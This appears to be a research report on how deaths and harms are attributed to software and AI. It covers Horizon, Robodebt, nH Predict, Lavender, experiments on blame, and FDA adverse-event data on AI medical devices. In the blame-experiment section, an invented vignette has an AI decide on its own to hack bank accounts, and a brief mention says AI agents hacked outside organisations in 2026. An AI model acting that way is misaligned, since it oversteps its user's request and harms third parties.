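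Product updates offer the best opportunity to study whether a chatbot's design affects deaths, because companies often release an update to some users before others. If OpenAI chose the order at random when it introduced a new way of responding to suicidal users, researchers could compare deaths and hospital admissions among people who had the update with those among people still waiting for it. The random order would keep differences in how people in crisis use chatbots from biasing the comparison. Such a study would compare one design with another, which is close to what the families have to prove when they claim that a safer design would have saved someone. It would not show what would happen without chatbots.

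No study linking suicides to chatbot logs in any of these ways appears to have been published by early December 2026, though researchers have studied milder outcomes. In a 2025 trial by Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks under randomly assigned conditions. Those who used it most were lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, but participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. At the global suicide rate, the expected number of suicides in a group of that size over four weeks is 0.007.

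Danish psychiatrists led by Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and found 38 whose chatbot use may have harmed them, most often by worsening delusions. They also found patients who seemed to benefit. Clinicians did not routinely ask about chatbots and wrote about them only when the subject came up, so 38 is probably an undercount. Some of those patients might have become just as ill without a chatbot.

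## Public inquiries into deaths linked to automated decisions

A chatbot's words reach the user directly, but other software harms people through an institution that acts on its output, for instance by demanding money, ending treatment or ordering an air strike. An investigator then has to establish that the software produced the output, that the institution acted because of it, and that this action led to the death.

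Public inquiries have examined deaths linked to automated decisions most fully for two systems that were not AI in the modern sense. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting software, recorded transactions and calculated how much money each branch should hold. Australia's Robodebt scheme applied a fixed formula to the incomes of people on welfare. Neither learned from data, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* describes Robodebt as "not technically an AI system". In both cases, much of the harm came from an institution's trust in its software's output, and predictive software raises the same problem.

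### How an inquiry reconstructs the chain

A British statutory inquiry and an Australian royal commission can both compel people to hand over documents and give evidence. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme obtained more than 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. In Britain, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) heard 298 witnesses over 226 days and gave participants about 2.3 million pages. Emails, error logs and legal advice can show who knew of a fault and when. Witnesses can explain what they did about it, though some have an incentive to be vague.

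The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025), chaired by the retired judge Sir Wyn Williams, has published the first of six volumes. It found that some employees of Fujitsu, which supplied the Horizon software, knew before its introduction in 1999 that it could show losses that had never happened. Some Post Office employees also knew, or should have known. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate" and made the postmasters who ran its branches pay for the false shortfalls. Williams estimates that courts convicted about 1,000 people in cases based on Horizon evidence.

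Several groups could have intervened. Fujitsu could have disclosed the errors, Post Office managers could have investigated a shortfall before demanding the money, and prosecutors could have told the courts that the data were unreliable. Judges were badly placed to notice the problem themselves because English law presumes that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence.

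Who knew about the errors matters mainly for assigning fault, but it also helps establish which counterfactual is realistic. If managers had reason to doubt the figures, the Post Office could realistically have checked them. Williams has yet to publish his detailed findings on this. In July 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* (Williams, 2026) reported that the other five volumes were still months from completion, partly because the law requires him to warn everyone he will criticise.

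### Thirteen suicides and the Horizon software

STV News' *Post Office Inquiry* (2025) states in its headline that the Horizon scandal "drove 13 people to suicide". Williams himself, however, wrote that he could not "make a definitive finding that there is a causal connection" between all 13 deaths and Horizon, but that he did "not rule it out as a real possibility".

The figure of 13 deaths comes from two formal requests made to the Post Office in March 2025. In its first reply, the Post Office named six former postmasters whose families say they took their own lives because Horizon showed a false shortfall. In its second, it named seven more people, none of them postmasters. The Post Office knew of these deaths mainly from compensation claims, and otherwise from the press.

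The figure of 13 is therefore a count of families' claims. Williams had no medical evidence from which to judge the individual deaths, and the law bars him from deciding civil liability. The true number of deaths to which Horizon contributed could be lower, if some of the 13 would have died regardless, or higher, because Williams accepts that families may not have reported every suicide. *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal* (Hyde, 2026) gives the number as "at least seven".

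At least 59 people told the inquiry that they had contemplated suicide because of their experiences with Horizon or the Post Office, and ten of them had attempted it. Their accounts make it much more believable that the Post Office's treatment of people led to some deaths, but cannot show which ones.

To spare the families, the inquiry examined only one suicide in any detail at its hearings, that of Martin Griffiths. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's *Case Illustrations* describes the events before his death. Griffiths had run a branch in Ellesmere Port since 1995. In about 2009, unexplained shortfalls became frequent and his mental health began to deteriorate. The Post Office suspended him without pay in 2011. By 2013 the alleged losses may have reached £102,000, and his parents had spent their savings of about £62,000 on repayments. In May 2013 robbers injured him at the branch, and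 a Post Office investigator held him partly to blame for the stolen money. In July he received notice that his contract would end. He died that October, aged 59.

The robbery may have contributed to his death, and it would probably have happened whatever accounting software the branch used. But his depression had started years earlier, along with the shortfalls, which is fairly good evidence that the false debts contributed too. The debts could do this only because the Post Office treated the figures as true, whereas an accountant who doubted them might have written them off.

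### Robodebt and the averaged income

From 2015 the Australian government used software to compare welfare payments with tax records. People on welfare had reported their income every fortnight, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the software spread each total evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives an income of A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those without work, so the person appears to have hidden earnings and to owe the government money.

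The scheme unlawfully raised A$1.76 billion in alleged debts against about 526,000 people, according to the prime minister in the transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. Unlike Horizon, the software worked as its designers intended. The error was in the rule it applied, and the scheme left recipients to prove the result wrong.

Officials had many chances to stop the Robodebt scheme. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) lists "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and the failure of the ombudsman and an appeals tribunal to hinder it. Osborne's *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* reports that Alan Tudge, the minister responsible, knew by July 2017 of two suicides that relatives had linked to the scheme, but did not order a full review.

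Catherine Holmes, the royal commissioner, was much more willing than Williams to attribute deaths to the scheme. One section of her report is headed "Deaths resulting from the scheme", and she wrote of people who took their own lives "because of the despair the scheme caused them". BBC's *Robodebt* reports that she found at least three known suicides and was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind". Information Age's account of the same findings mentions only two, perhaps because Holmes said only that the third death "appears to have resulted" from a letter sent under the scheme.

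She had more evidence about individual deaths than Williams did. Rhys Cauzzo died at 28, about ten weeks after debt collectors began to pursue him for A$17,000. The New Daily (2023) reports that they sent six letters and rang him 13 times, and that the government later reduced the debt to zero. Kath Madgwick, whose son Jarrad died at 22, made a but-for claim in a Senate submission quoted by SBS's *Mothers whose sons took their lives after robodebts detail anguish*, saying that without the letter and the threat of a debt "my son would be sitting next to me today". Both men's mothers accepted that their sons had earlier mental-health difficulties, so attributing the deaths to the debts depends largely on the timing of events after the letters.

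In 2019 the government disclosed that 2,030 people had died between July 2016 and October 2018 after receiving a letter. It had not recorded the causes, so the total is weak evidence of how many deaths the scheme contributed to. At Australia's usual suicide rate of about 12 per 100,000 a year, about 63 suicides would be expected annually among 526,000 people even without the scheme. Tudge made a similar point in his defence, saying that social workers at the welfare agency handle about 5,000 referrals a year for people at risk of suicide. As with chatbots, a high base rate makes single deaths hard to attribute, but it is a poor reason not to review the scheme, because it also means that many people who received letters were already in danger.

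### nH Predict and denied care

UnitedHealth, the largest health insurer in the United States, is being sued over nH Predict, software that learns from data. Its subsidiary naviHealth developed the software, which compares a patient with records of about six million others to estimate how long the patient will need nursing or rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in November 2023, patients and families allege that the insurer stopped paying when the predicted stay ran out, even if doctors advised more care. They also allege that managers told staff to keep stays within 1% of the prediction.

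UnitedHealth responds that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff and families plan care, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. In effect, the company accepts that the software was involved but denies that it contributed to any refusal. Internal records could test this by showing how often staff departed from the tool's predictions. If they almost never did, a staff member's signature on a refusal would be weak evidence that the person had decided independently of the tool.

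The plaintiffs also allege that patients win more than 90% of appeals against these refusals. That suggests many refusals were wrong, but the plaintiffs say only about 0.2% of patients appeal, and those patients may have unusually strong cases. Reversals were also common before the dispute. Federal inspectors found that insurers running this type of Medicare plan overturned 75% of appealed refusals between 2014 and 2016. A US Senate subcommittee found stronger evidence of a change. It reported in 2024 that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for requests for such care rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. But the company was automating several parts of its review process at the time, so the rise can't be attributed to one tool.

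A refusal of coverage can be wrongful without contributing to a death. Gene Lokken broke his leg and ankle at 91, and his insurer stopped paying after less than three weeks of therapy. His family paid about $150,000 for his care until he died the following year. Because he continued to receive care, the clearest effect of the refusal was financial. The link between refusal and death would be stronger for a patient who went home without care and died of something that nurses would probably have caught.

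In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed several claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the plaintiffs continue with claims that UnitedHealth broke its contract and its duty of good faith, which they could win without any court deciding why a patient died. The case appears to be unresolved as of early December 2026.

### Lavender and the bombing of Gaza

One of the most detailed records of automated military targeting comes from journalism. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* on Lavender, a system that rated how likely people in Gaza were to be militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war that began in October 2023. They said officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male, although the army had found errors in about 10% of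 a sample. They also said commanders accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

The Israeli military denied that it uses AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said analysts must verify each target independently. No official inquiry appears to have published the strike records that could confirm or refute this account. Tuovinen finds it hard to say how much of the controversy over these systems is about AI and how much is about the high rate of civilian casualties.

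Software that finds targets faster can increase the number of strikes. The number of bystanders killed in each strike depends more on the limits that commanders set. Invented figures show how the two interact:

| | Loose limits: 5 bystanders killed per strike | Strict limits: 1 per strike |
|---|---|---|
| With the software: 1,000 strikes | 5,000 deaths | 1,000 deaths |
| Without it: 600 strikes | 3,000 deaths | 600 deaths |

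Under loose limits, the operation would have killed 3,000 bystanders without the software, and faster target selection added 2,000. Under strict limits, the same software would have added 400. Tightening the limits while keeping the software would have prevented 4,000 deaths, twice as many as removing the software under the loose limits.

Careless target selection is a separate cause of deaths. If a proper check would have rejected one target in ten, skipping it led to 100 extra strikes, which killed the people wrongly targeted and, under loose limits, 500 more bystanders. Attributing these errors to the software rather than the hurried checking also requires knowing how often officers chose the wrong person when they made the lists by hand.

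This assumes that a shortage of targets was limiting the bombing. If the air force was short of aircraft or bombs instead, it might have carried out 1,000 strikes from other lists. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that a related system had produced 100 targets a day, up from 50 per year, and that the military attacked half of them. This suggests that targets had once been scarce but that something else had since become the limit.

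To replace the invented figures with real ones, investigators would need:

- a record for each strike of who or what first proposed the target, how long a person spent checking it and what other evidence they saw
- the names that checkers rejected, and error rates for lists made with and without the software
- the number of civilian deaths that commanders expected and allowed, and an independent count of those who died
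- data on aircraft, bombs and waiting targets, to show what would have happened if fewer names had been available

### Removing the software or removing the policy

As in the sepsis example, the software's contribution in all four cases depends on what an investigator imagines in its place.

| Case | Remove the software, keep the policy | Keep the software, change the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Branches make ordinary bookkeeping errors, and the Post Office still demands the money | The Post Office investigates shortfalls before demanding payment |
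| Robodebt | Clerks average incomes by hand | Staff check payslips before raising a debt |
| nH Predict | Staff still have to shorten stays, using their own estimates | Doctors' advice takes priority over the prediction |
| Lavender | Officers compile lists more slowly, under the same limits on civilian deaths | Officers check each name properly, under stricter limits |

Removing the software would make the least difference where people were already determined to reach the same result. An insurer that wants shorter stays can set a target without a prediction. Removing Horizon would have made more difference, because its errors created debts that would not otherwise have existed. But a Post Office that blamed postmasters for every shortfall would have treated some of them unjustly even with paper accounts.

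An unlawful income-averaging formula made Robodebt's debts false, and automation made it easy to send them to hundreds of thousands of people. A clerk who averaged someone's income by hand would have produced the same false debt. But staff had previously followed up about 20,000 income discrepancies a year, while the automated scheme sent about 20,000 letters a week at its height. At the old pace, clerks using the same formula would have reached about one fiftieth as many people. Holmes's commission expected more advanced systems to increase this danger because of the "speed and scale at which AI can be deployed", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

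## Experiments on how people divide blame between a person and an AI

Verdicts, accident reports, inquiry findings and news stories all depend on someone's judgement of the cause, as do databases whose staff code events from those stories. If these people share a bias in favour of the machine or the human, all their counts will be skewed in the same direction.

*Characteristics of media-reported road traffic crashes involving low-level automated vehicles in China* uses news reports from 2015 to 2025 and lists distracted driving as a factor in 28.7% of crashes involving cars with low-level automation, compared with 9.8% of other crashes. Drivers of such cars may pay less attention, but police and reporters may also look harder for a distracted driver when the car has driver assistance, which would produce the same gap.

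To study how people divide blame between a person and an AI, psychologists use vignettes, which are short invented stories. They give different people versions that differ in a detail and ask them to rate how much each party is to blame, usually from 0 to 100.

### One bank hack, told several ways

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments, each with 50 to about 160 British and American participants. In the basic story, a user named Henry Brown asks a widely used AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack hundreds of bank accounts. Participants rated how far Brown and the AI each caused the losses, how blameworthy each was, and how well each could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without each party, a version of the but-for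 question.

On average, participants gave the AI 80 for cause and Brown 42. The effect size was 0.78, meaning that the average gap was 0.78 times the standard deviation of the individual gaps, which is fairly large. The second experiment varied who made the decisions:

| Version | Cause: AI | Cause: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User tells the AI to hack the bank | 62 | 82 | 47 | 87 |
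| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 80 | 51 | 74 | 50 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 78 | 48 | 73 | 49 |

The AI's causal rating rose by about 17 points when the AI chose the method, but did not rise further when it also chose the goal. The user is malicious only in the first version, where the AI has the least autonomy, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the user's bad intent from that of the AI's autonomy.

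The third experiment swapped the roles: the AI gave the instructions and the human did the hacking. A human who ordered the hack had scored 82 for cause, but an AI that gave the same order scored 56. A human who carried out the order scored 84, compared with 62 for an AI. Even when the hacker chose the method independently, the human scored 93 and the AI 80. Participants therefore judged the AI more harshly than Brown in the basic story because of what it did, and would have judged a person who did the same even more harshly.

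Ratings also depended on who else was in the story. When Carro and Lagnado added a developer who had skipped safety tests, participants rated the developer's causal role at about 82. The user's ratings fell, while the AI's hardly changed. In another experiment, they split the AI into a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out, and the causal rating of a user who had only asked for money dropped from 51 to 25. Unlike Shapley shares, these ratings did not have to total 100%, so adding another party did not force the user's rating down.

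### Ratings of cause and ratings of blame

When the user ordered the hack, participants rated the user 20 points higher than the AI for cause and 39 points higher for blame. On the but-for question, they thought the losses were unlikely without the user (24 out of 100) and also without the AI (22), and the difference was not reliable. They seem to have understood that the hack needed both, even though they rated the user as more of a cause.

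When counting deaths, a coder who asks who was to blame would record such a case as human misuse, while one who applies the but-for test would record that the AI contributed too. Asking what "caused" the harm does not solve the problem, because people's answers partly reflect their moral judgement.

Many experiments don't separate blame from cause. The best-known study of shared-control cars averages ratings of blame and cause into a single score, and others measure only "responsibility", which can mean either.

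### When the driver and the car both make a mistake

That study is by Awad, Levine, Bonnefon and colleagues (2020), who collected their first data in 2017, before the Tempe crash. In their stories, a car with a main driver and a backup driver kills a pedestrian. The backup driver is supposed to correct errors, and either driver can be a human or a machine.

In the first experiment, when the main driver was on a safe course and the backup steered into the pedestrian, participants rated the backup about 64 points higher than the main driver. Whether the backup was human made little difference. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the backup failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine. Much of this gap came from leniency towards the machine. For the same behaviour, participants rated a machine driver 68 if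 its backup was another machine and 57 if its backup was human.

The gap was smaller in later experiments, at about 11 points when the stories looked like newspaper articles and 2.6 points when a polling company gave similar articles to a representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and colleagues warn that juries may put too little pressure on carmakers. A gap of 2.6 points out of 100 is weak support for that warning, since a real jury should resemble the national sample more than the volunteers in the earlier experiments.

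Other researchers seem to have found the opposite. Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021), in *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however hard the situation was. Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, found the same in five of six crashes, each described identically except for who was driving. In the sixth, people blamed the human more, apparently because a human driver could have foreseen the danger better.

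These results are compatible with the earlier ones because Franklin and Zhang compared a self-driving car with a different car driven by a person, whereas Awad compared a person and a machine sharing one car. People can judge a self-driving car harshly and still excuse it when somebody was meant to be watching it. In Awad's second experiment, a fully automated car scored 76 and one with a human backup scored 60.

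Supervision may therefore matter more than being human. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) tested this more directly with 628 people and stories in which a human and a machine acted independently. Participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, regardless of which was the machine. In the role-swapped bank stories, however, the human still scored higher for the same act, even though nobody was supervising.

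### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that a person working with an automated system can take the blame for a failure over which they had little control. Elish compares this person to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. According to EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. Elish developed the concept from case studies of well-known accidents and their media coverage. It fits the Tempe case, in which prosecutors charged only the operator, better than Benavides, in which jurors also held Tesla partly responsible.

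To show that a crumple zone exists, an experiment has to establish both that people blame the operator most and that the operator could have done little. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) came closest to showing both. Its 250 participants read about a car that drives itself well for a long time, then suddenly signals the driver to take over. The driver fails and the car crashes. Some read that the driver was alert, others that the driver was using the entertainment screen or daydreaming.

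Participants recognised that distracted drivers were less aware of the road and less able to avoid the crash. They still held the driver mainly responsible, rating the manufacturer's responsibility about 56 points lower than the driver's and the car's about 65 points lower. They did not blame the driver less, or the manufacturer more, when they thought the driver was less able to intervene. Blaming someone who chose to read the news is reasonable, since that choice is why they couldn't react, but blaming daydreamers just as much is harder to justify because long periods of supervision make people's minds wander.

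In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) told 1,801 people that a two-member team at a bank had made a harmful mistake, without saying which member was at fault. Participants assigned 7 to 14 points more responsibility to a human whose partner was an AI than to one whose partner was another human, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers suggest this is because people see an AI as having less freedom to act. If the same happens at work, a nurse interviewed by an investigator after a missed sepsis alert may take the blame for what was largely the software's failure.

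There is also evidence against the idea of a moral crumple zone. McManus, Mesick and Rutchick, in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, found that as drivers and soldiers became less involved in the harm, people blamed them less and others more. In the bank story with a careless developer, participants thought the developer was more of a cause than the user, even though the user had left the AI unsupervised. The idea is a fairly good description of people whose official job is to watch a machine, but not of users in general.

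### Where the blame goes when the AI cannot take it

An AI system can't be at fault in court because it is not a legal person. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested how jurors might reassign the fault they would otherwise give the AI. The researchers asked 199 Americans to divide fault between a victim, the company that deployed an AI, the person using it and the AI itself, in stories about harms such as a faked kidnapping and lost business data. About 36% of participants gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then ruled the AI out and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

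Three participants had started with the same division: 10% to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Their second answers were very different:

| | Victim | Company | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company takes over the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Everyone's share grows in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Victim and user take more than that | 25% | 30% | 45% |

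In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, some of its share went to the victim or the user. Much of that was proportional growth, as in the table's middle row. In 26 of 95 answers, the victim or user took more than their proportional share, which is better evidence that blame shifted to them. The company's share could also fall, as in the last row, despite no new information about what the company did. A coding form with no place for the software could distort a tally of causes in the same way.

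### Doctors and therapists

Experiments in medicine mostly concern fault. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged radiologists who had missed an abnormality. They considered a radiologist more culpable if an AI had found the abnormality. Someone who dismisses a correct warning may well be more at fault, even though the missed diagnosis does the patient the same harm, so this isn't necessarily a bias. The usual reliability of the warnings also matters. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that mock jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rates.

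In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) told participants that a doctor's decision had harmed a cancer patient and asked only whether the decision was reasonable. When the AI had recommended standard treatment, 1,202 Americans rated the decision's reasonableness at 5.45 out of 7 if the doctor followed the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. The gap was nearly the same among 248 German physicians, at 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI had recommended non-standard treatment, ratings did not differ meaningfully between doctors who followed the advice and doctors who rejected it.

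In *Cause and Blame Attribution to AI and Human Agents*, the study closest to the chatbot lawsuits, Qiao, Belkin and Lagnado asked 298 people about a patient who harmed herself a few hours after talking to a human or AI therapist. Ratings of cause and blame did not differ reliably between the two therapists, even though participants often thought the human was better able to foresee the outcome. Participants blamed a cold human therapist much more than the person who had trained them, but blamed a cold AI and its developer about equally. The patient's own choice made up 24% of explanations for the self-harm when the therapist had been warm and attentive, against 4% when the therapist had been cold. Jurors who read a chat log may similarly treat its tone as evidence of causation.

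### What invented cases leave out

Participants who read a vignette are given facts that real investigators have to find. In the bank study, they are told that the AI chose to hack, which might be the main dispute in a real case. They don't hear lawyers or argue with other jurors. Many of the vignettes involve lost money rather than a death.

Most of these experiments also have no correct answer to compare the ratings with. If people's blame ratings are 17 points higher for a human than for a machine that made a similar mistake, the label clearly affects their ratings, but they could be too hard on the human, too easy on the machine, or right to expect more of a person.

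Attitudes may also change. Awad's first participants answered five years before ChatGPT came out, and people who see AI agents work for days without help may think of them as more autonomous. The story about the bank is already less far-fetched. Nguyen and colleagues note that AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked into outside organisations in 2026. But some judgements seem fairly stable. Tacconelli's 2023 American results reproduced those of an earlier study.

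### Biases that a coding procedure could reduce

None of these experiments tested a form for coding incidents, but their results suggest some precautions:

- Ask the but-for question about each party before asking about fault. In the story with the malicious user, this was the one measure on which the user and the AI came out about equal.
- Fix the list of parties in advance, always including the software, its developer and the organisation using it. Otherwise a user's rating may depend on how finely somebody has divided up the AI.
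- Record what the operator could realistically have done in the time available. Beckers's participants noticed this but ignored it when they assigned responsibility, so the form would need a rule for using the answer.
- Give some coders a version of the case in which the human and the machine have swapped places. If the answers change, the coders should have to point to a real difference in ability or duty that explains it.

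Nguyen and colleagues also asked yes-or-no questions about whether each party had contributed to the harm, had been obliged to prevent it, and had been able to. The answers predicted the order of fault quite well, but the percentages less well. A party whose answers implied more fault received at least as large a share in 84% of comparisons, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled at random. But when two parties had identical answers, their shares were within 10 percentage points of each other only 37% of the time. Questions like these could support a ranking of the parties, but not a claim that the software was 33% responsible.

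Such rules would still be necessary if language models replaced human coders. In *Could ChatGPT and co. replace forensic experts?*, three models assessed nine invented medical cases five times each and reached the same kind of conclusion as a panel of experts in 86 of 135 attempts. In a case about an amoxicillin allergy, the panel found fault, and so did ChatGPT in all five attempts, but Gemini never did.

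No procedure can restore facts that the original report left out, as Cruise's first report left out the dragging.

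## Adverse-event reports on medical devices that use AI

When a medical device may have contributed to a death in the United States, its manufacturer must report the death to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency publishes adverse-event reports in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), and researchers who study harm from medical AI rely heavily on it.

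### How a report reaches the FDA

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused or contributed to, normally within 30 days of learning about them. They must also report malfunctions that hurt nobody but would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone if they happened again. Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to the FDA and the manufacturer, and serious injuries to the manufacturer. Doctors, patients and relatives can report voluntarily.

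Nearly every report falls under death, injury or malfunction. According to FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database*, a report belongs under "death" only if the reporter believes the device was, or may have been, a factor. The agency states that a report does not in itself show that the device caused the harm. It also warns against using MAUDE to estimate how often a harm occurs, because many events go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and the database lacks a denominator, such as the number of times each device was used.

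In March 2026 the FDA announced that a new system for all the products it regulates would replace MAUDE by the end of May. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) uses data from June, so MAUDE was still producing data after that date. *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, explains that the new system makes reports easier to search but leaves companies' reporting duties unchanged. The gaps in the reports will therefore probably remain.

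### Three searches of one database

Researchers studying AI devices must first identify which devices use AI. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 regulators' databases and found that most do not tag devices as using AI. The FDA compiles a separate list by hand, with no clear threshold for inclusion. Three research teams have linked lists of AI devices to MAUDE in different ways and got quite different results.

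| Devices included | Reports | Injuries | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 devices that documents confirmed use machine learning; reports from 2015 to October 2021 | 266 | 25 | 1, plus 1 coded as "other" |
| All 691 on the FDA's list that it cleared by July 2023; only 36 had any reports | 489 | 30 | 1 |
| 823 cleared devices; reports from 2010 to 2023 | 943 | 84 | 2 |

The bottom row comes from *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Both deaths it counts involved users of the same blood glucose meter. One report says the death was unrelated to the meter, and the other gives no sign that the meter was involved. Under the FDA's rule, neither should be in the death category.

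The deaths in the top row are more informative. In one, an ultrasound scan failed to show a leaking heart valve because the user had replaced the manufacturer's settings, and nobody knows whether the resulting delay in treatment made a difference. The other appears in an anonymous complaint that insulin-dosing software lowered patients' blood sugar too aggressively. The manufacturer could not confirm the complaint, which is classified as "other" rather than as a death. A count of MAUDE's death reports would therefore include two people whose glucose meter probably worked correctly and omit the one death that somebody blamed on a program's recommendations.

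Reports also cluster around a few products. Two of them, the glucose meter and a laboratory machine that identifies microbes, account for 594 of the 943 reports that Babic and colleagues found. These two products may be worse than others, but they may also have more users, or their manufacturers may report more diligently.

### Algorithm, data or user

Researchers read each of the 266 reports to see what had gone wrong. In 218 (82%), the device failed to capture data or captured bad data. Most of these reports concerned one model of mammography machine and described mechanical faults, such as a scanner arm that moved unexpectedly. Errors in the algorithm's processing were the main problem in only 25 reports (about 9%).

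Mistakes in using the device accounted for 18 reports. Patients were harmed in 10 of these (56%), compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device (13%), a relative risk of 4.2. Manufacturers have to report many malfunctions that harm nobody, but they may learn of a user's mistake mainly when somebody gets hurt, so the ratio doesn't show that user errors are four times as dangerous. The reports also don't show how often either kind of problem occurs in practice.

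Even the distinction between device error and user error is debatable. Five people used a home heart monitor while having a heart attack, and it reported that their rhythm was normal. At least one put off going to hospital as a result. The manufacturer called these user errors, because the monitor detects irregular rhythms and is labelled as unable to detect heart attacks. But someone with chest pain could easily take "normal" to mean that nothing is wrong. If that person would have gone to hospital sooner after seeing a clearer message, the product's design contributed to the delay, even though the software worked as intended.

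Many reports give too little information to tell whether AI played a part. Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 on devices from the FDA's AI list. At least 115 of these mention software, algorithms or programming, which could mean ordinary code rather than AI. At least 16 reports alleged that Medtronic's AI-assisted heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed them and concluded that the device had missed only one such event. It blamed some of the others on how the data were displayed, but would not fully explain what happened in each.

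Many reports also lack basic facts. In Babic and colleagues' sample, 32% of reports lack the date of the event, compared with 22% for medical devices generally, and all of them lack the location. The location is one of the more useful facts for an investigator, because a model that works well in one hospital can do badly in another with different patients.

Babic and colleagues also discuss a patient whose heart scan analysis was wrongly negative. The company reported an injury, then found that a human analyst had made the mistake. Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label because the software was not at fault. That seems too strict, since the FDA's rules explicitly count user error as a possible factor in a reportable event, and a patient who relies on the result is harmed either way. The report needs a separate field for the part that failed.

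### Recalls

A recall is better evidence of a defect than a single report, because a company has looked into the problem and decided to act. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices that the FDA authorised up to August 2024. Companies recalled 43 of them (4.8%), half of these within about 15 months of authorisation.

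Ren and colleagues examined whether devices with weaker evidence were more likely to be recalled, meaning withdrawn or corrected. Of the devices with a clinical performance study, 2.6% had a recall, compared with 7.8% of those without one. The difference shrank after they adjusted for other characteristics. Devices with missing information about such a study had 1.39 times the recall rate of those with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference. For devices with reported usage problems, the ratio was 3.33, with a range of 0.97 to 10.71. Ren and colleagues treat both results as signs of higher risk because they accept an 80% probability as evidence, a fairly lenient standard. They also recorded only whether a device had ever had a report of usage problems, so some reports may have come after the recall.

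The clearest result is that products combining software with hardware had more than four times the recall rate of software alone (range 1.92 to 10.66). Hardware adds parts that can break, so a recall of an AI-enabled scanner may have nothing to do with its AI.

Another study found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled, most often for diagnostic or measurement errors, according to Healthcare Dive. Neither figure is a good guide to deaths, because companies also recall products for faults that have hurt nobody.

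### The TruDi sinus-surgery system

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, added machine learning to TruDi in 2021, after selling the device for about three years. Reuters found that the FDA had received eight reports about TruDi before the change, seven of malfunctions and one of an injury. The FDA has received at least 100 since then.

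The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025, and most allege that TruDi showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. Spinal fluid leaked from one patient's nose, and a surgeon punctured the base of another's skull. Two others, Erin Ralph and Donna Fernihough, had strokes after damage to a carotid artery, which carries blood to the brain. Both are suing in Texas. Fernihough's suit alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology.

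Acclarent denies the allegations and says it only distributed the system. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says the reports show only that TruDi was in use during operations in which something went wrong, and that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link. Integra is right that the reports don't prove a causal link, but they don't rule one out either. Reuters could not verify the lawsuits' claims, partly because a court order restricts access to the evidence.

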